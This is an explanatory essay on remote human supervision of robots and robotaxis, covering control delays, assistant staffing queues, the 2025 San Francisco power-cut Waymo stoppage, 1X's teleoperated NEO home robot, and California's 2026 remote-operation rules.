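In *Teleoperation*, Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues (2019) had 28 people drive in a simulator with various delays. A delay of about 300 ms was enough to make them drive worse, but variation in the delay did not consistently do so.

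Shorter delays are enough to impair precise hand movements. MacKenzie and Ware (1993), in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, had people move a cursor to targets on a screen. With a lag of 225 ms, they took 64% longer and their error rate more than tripled. Moving a cursor is much simpler than controlling a robot hand, but grasping a cup by its handle also takes repeated corrections by eye.

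Operators change how they work when the delay is a second or more. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, found that they made a short movement, then waited to see the result before making the next one. If a task takes 20 movements, a one-second delay adds at least 20 seconds. That is tolerable when moving a cup on a table, but the method doesn't work for driving in traffic because the car can't stop after every metre.

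Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) gives average delays of about 150 ms for Waymo's assistants in the United States and 250 ms for those in the Philippines. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers 1.7 metres in 150 ms and 2.8 metres in 250 ms. An assistant can work with either delay because the car steers and brakes itself. A remote driver in the Philippines would face an average delay close to the one that impaired driving in the simulator, and some delays would be longer.

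### One person and 50 actions a second

Keeping a person "in the loop", a common answer to doubts about learned control, is impractical for a robot running π0.5 if the person must approve every chunk of actions. That would mean 57,600 decisions in an eight-hour shift, or one every half second. Each chunk covers only a second of movement, so if the person spent a second looking at it, all its actions would be out of date before the robot could start.

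The person could instead watch the video and intervene only when something looks wrong. Suppose the video takes 125 ms to arrive, the person needs 700 ms to notice a problem and press stop, and the command takes another 125 ms to reach the robot. In that time, the robot carries out 47 more actions, and a hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 48 cm before the arm even starts to brake.

This also assumes that the person was paying attention. In experiments Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps and missed more of them after the first half hour. Supervising a robot that rarely fails is the same kind of task. A failure detector can draw the supervisor's attention, though its alarm may come after the mistake.

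People give wrong answers even when they have enough time. Blasting News reports that, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board, a remote assistant told a Waymo car to continue past a school bus whose lights were flashing.

People can still help with decisions that can wait, such as whether to drive around a blocked lane or which objects on a table are rubbish, but they can't replace the robot's own limits and stops. The robot also needs somewhere safe to wait for an answer, which a car in the middle of a junction doesn't have.

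### How many assistants a fleet needs

Suppose 100 robots each need two minutes of help every 50 minutes. The average number of busy assistants is

100 × 2/50 = 4

Four assistants would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of just over a minute with five assistants and 17 seconds with six.

Six assistants can handle three requests a minute, and the robots normally make two. If the rate rises by more than half, a queue grows. If all 100 robots ask at once, the assistants need 100 × 2/6, or about 33 minutes, to clear the queue. Clearing it in five minutes would take 40 assistants, of whom an average of 36 would normally be idle.

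The lower staffing figures therefore hold only if robots get into difficulty independently, but a flood, a power cut or a faulty update can affect the whole fleet at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote assistant to confirm that they may go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up.

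Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. It counted 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The first hours passed without notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The fleet's cars stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times, for a total of at least 53 hours. In more than 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that the count also includes stops caused by things other than the backlog, such as ordinary congestion.

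The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that must be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

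The city had trouble reaching the company too. Its dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's CEO at 5:46 p.m. about a car that was blocking a fire truck.

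Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. But the software contributed, because it generated the requests. Waymo had introduced these checks during its early deployment and says they worked in smaller outages.

Since then, Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and its staff can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Reducing requests is probably more practical than keeping dozens of spare assistants, but it removes a human check in conditions the cars rarely encounter.

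More assistants might not have cleared the streets quickly. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. When that happens, staff may have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars. Blasting News puts the number of assistants at about 70, and Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars. Those figures imply about 36 cars per assistant, or more if the 70 don't all work at the same time.

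### Mass stoppages in 2026

More than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan one evening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system malfunction" without elaborating. Because so many cars stopped on the same evening, the failures probably had a common cause, which could have been a server, a network or the cars' own software.

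On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of battery power and needed towing. They blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). A remote assistant can't move a car with an empty battery, so a fleet also needs enough staff who can go to stranded cars.

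### A home robot that an employee can drive

The robotics company 1X opened orders for its humanoid home robot NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or a monthly fee, with deliveries planned from 2026. If NEO can't do a chore by itself, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee controls it with a virtual-reality headset. The employee sees the home through the robot's cameras.

Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch, with an employee operating it remotely throughout. The robot took about five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher. Some delay is acceptable in slow work like this because the operator can pause between movements, as in Sheridan and Ferrell's experiments. A two-legged robot's balance has to be controlled on board because a similar delay could make it fall.

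At the launch, 1X said that an employee could take control only with the owner's approval. Owners could also mark parts of the home as off limits, and software could blur people in the video. 1X's CEO, Bernt Børnich, said openly that the company needed data from customers' homes to improve the robot.

The owner can't consent on behalf of guests or a cleaner, and they and any children may not know that someone is watching. Blurring people in the video still leaves a letter on the table readable. An owner who lets a 1X employee load the dishwasher through the robot may not want the company to keep the video and train its models on it, so those uses need separate consent. The launch terms came before the first deliveries, so they are evidence of what 1X promised, not of how its operators behave in customers' homes.

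### Records and updates under central control

A company that runs its robots centrally can collect complete records, but outsiders depend on what it releases. Waymo could count every two-minute stop in a city because its cars send it data. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that, at a regulatory conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret. Three weeks later, it published the number of stops but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future.

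For a robot controlled by π0.5 running on a server, a useful log would contain the time of each image, the arrival time of each action chunk, the model version, the actions executed and any human command. An investigator could then tell whether a chunk arrived late or contained bad actions.

Central control also lets a company test an update on part of the fleet first. Suppose a company has 10,000 robots, and a new model causes a serious fault once every 1,000 robot-hours on average. If the company installs the model on 100 robots, they accumulate 3,000 robot-hours in 30 hours. The company can expect three faults in that time and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The whole fleet would have about 300 faults in the same 30 hours. Once the company has found the problem, it can withdraw the model from every robot running it.

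However, a trial on 100 robots can miss problems that depend on the size of the fleet. Several hundred cars overloaded the remote assistants with requests about dark traffic lights, which a hundred cars might never have done.

The same update channel can correct a shared fault. In December 2025, Waymo issued a software recall because some of its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Changing a habit like this in human drivers means retraining each one.

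An update can also change a home robot's familiar behaviour overnight. An owner who has learned that the robot always stops for the dog can't tell whether the updated version still does. A plain-language notice of the changes would help. A right to refuse updates would give owners more control, but it could leave known security flaws unrepaired.

### Who is responsible

Suppose a home robot drops a pan on someone's foot after a chunk of actions arrives late. The robot's maker set the limit on the age of actions, another company supplied the model, a network operator delivered the chunk, and a remote assistant may have approved the task, so each can blame the others. Investigators can use logs to find out who caused the delay, but they can't tell from the logs who was responsible for making sure that a delay couldn't hurt anyone.

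The San Francisco stoppage raises the same difficulty. The electricity company's substation caught fire, but Waymo decided how its cars would respond to dark signals and how many people would answer them. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup for a catastrophic failure. Matthew Wansley, a law professor, and his coauthor propose that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive.

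### Rules for remote operators

California adopted detailed rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. Remote drivers and assistants need training and a valid driving licence, and they must be able to immobilise the car. The DMV has confirmed that a foreign licence counts, so Waymo can keep using assistants in the Philippines. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the rules set no such limit for other remote drivers.

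Since 1 July 2026, companies running autonomous vehicles in California have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, with staff who know the vehicle's situation. Officials can also declare an area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars out, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If a company's cars cause problems, the DMV can now restrict the size of its fleet or where it operates. Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke the company's permit.

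Police can also issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) dates this power to 1 July 2026, although the Assembly's paper gives 1 January. The manufacturer has to respond to the notice, but according to the Assembly's paper, the notice carries no specified penalty.

Before a company runs cars without a driver, it must describe what its remote assistants see, how quickly they respond, and the average and maximum delay between them and the cars. It must also describe how it tested that its operations work despite the delay.

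The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold, but it doesn't apply to questions from the cars, which overloaded Waymo's assistants. Neither the DMV's announcement nor the Assembly's summary mentions a minimum number of assistants per car. The utilities regulator is working on its own rules, but *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision published on 4 September, doesn't cover staffing. The earliest the commission could vote on it is 8 October 2026.

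The new reporting duties would also not cover most stops like those in San Francisco. Companies must report an "immobilization" only if the car stops in an active lane and then needs retrieval or a human driver. At least 96% of Waymo's 1,593 stops would not count, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. The utilities regulator's measure, which covers stops of two minutes or more, does count these stops. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a data recorder as covering the 30 seconds before a collision, so the recorder would not help with a car that only stands still.

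All these rules apply to vehicles on public roads. They don't require a 1X employee to hold a licence to operate a NEO remotely in a customer's home, or 1X to report the video delay to the DMV.
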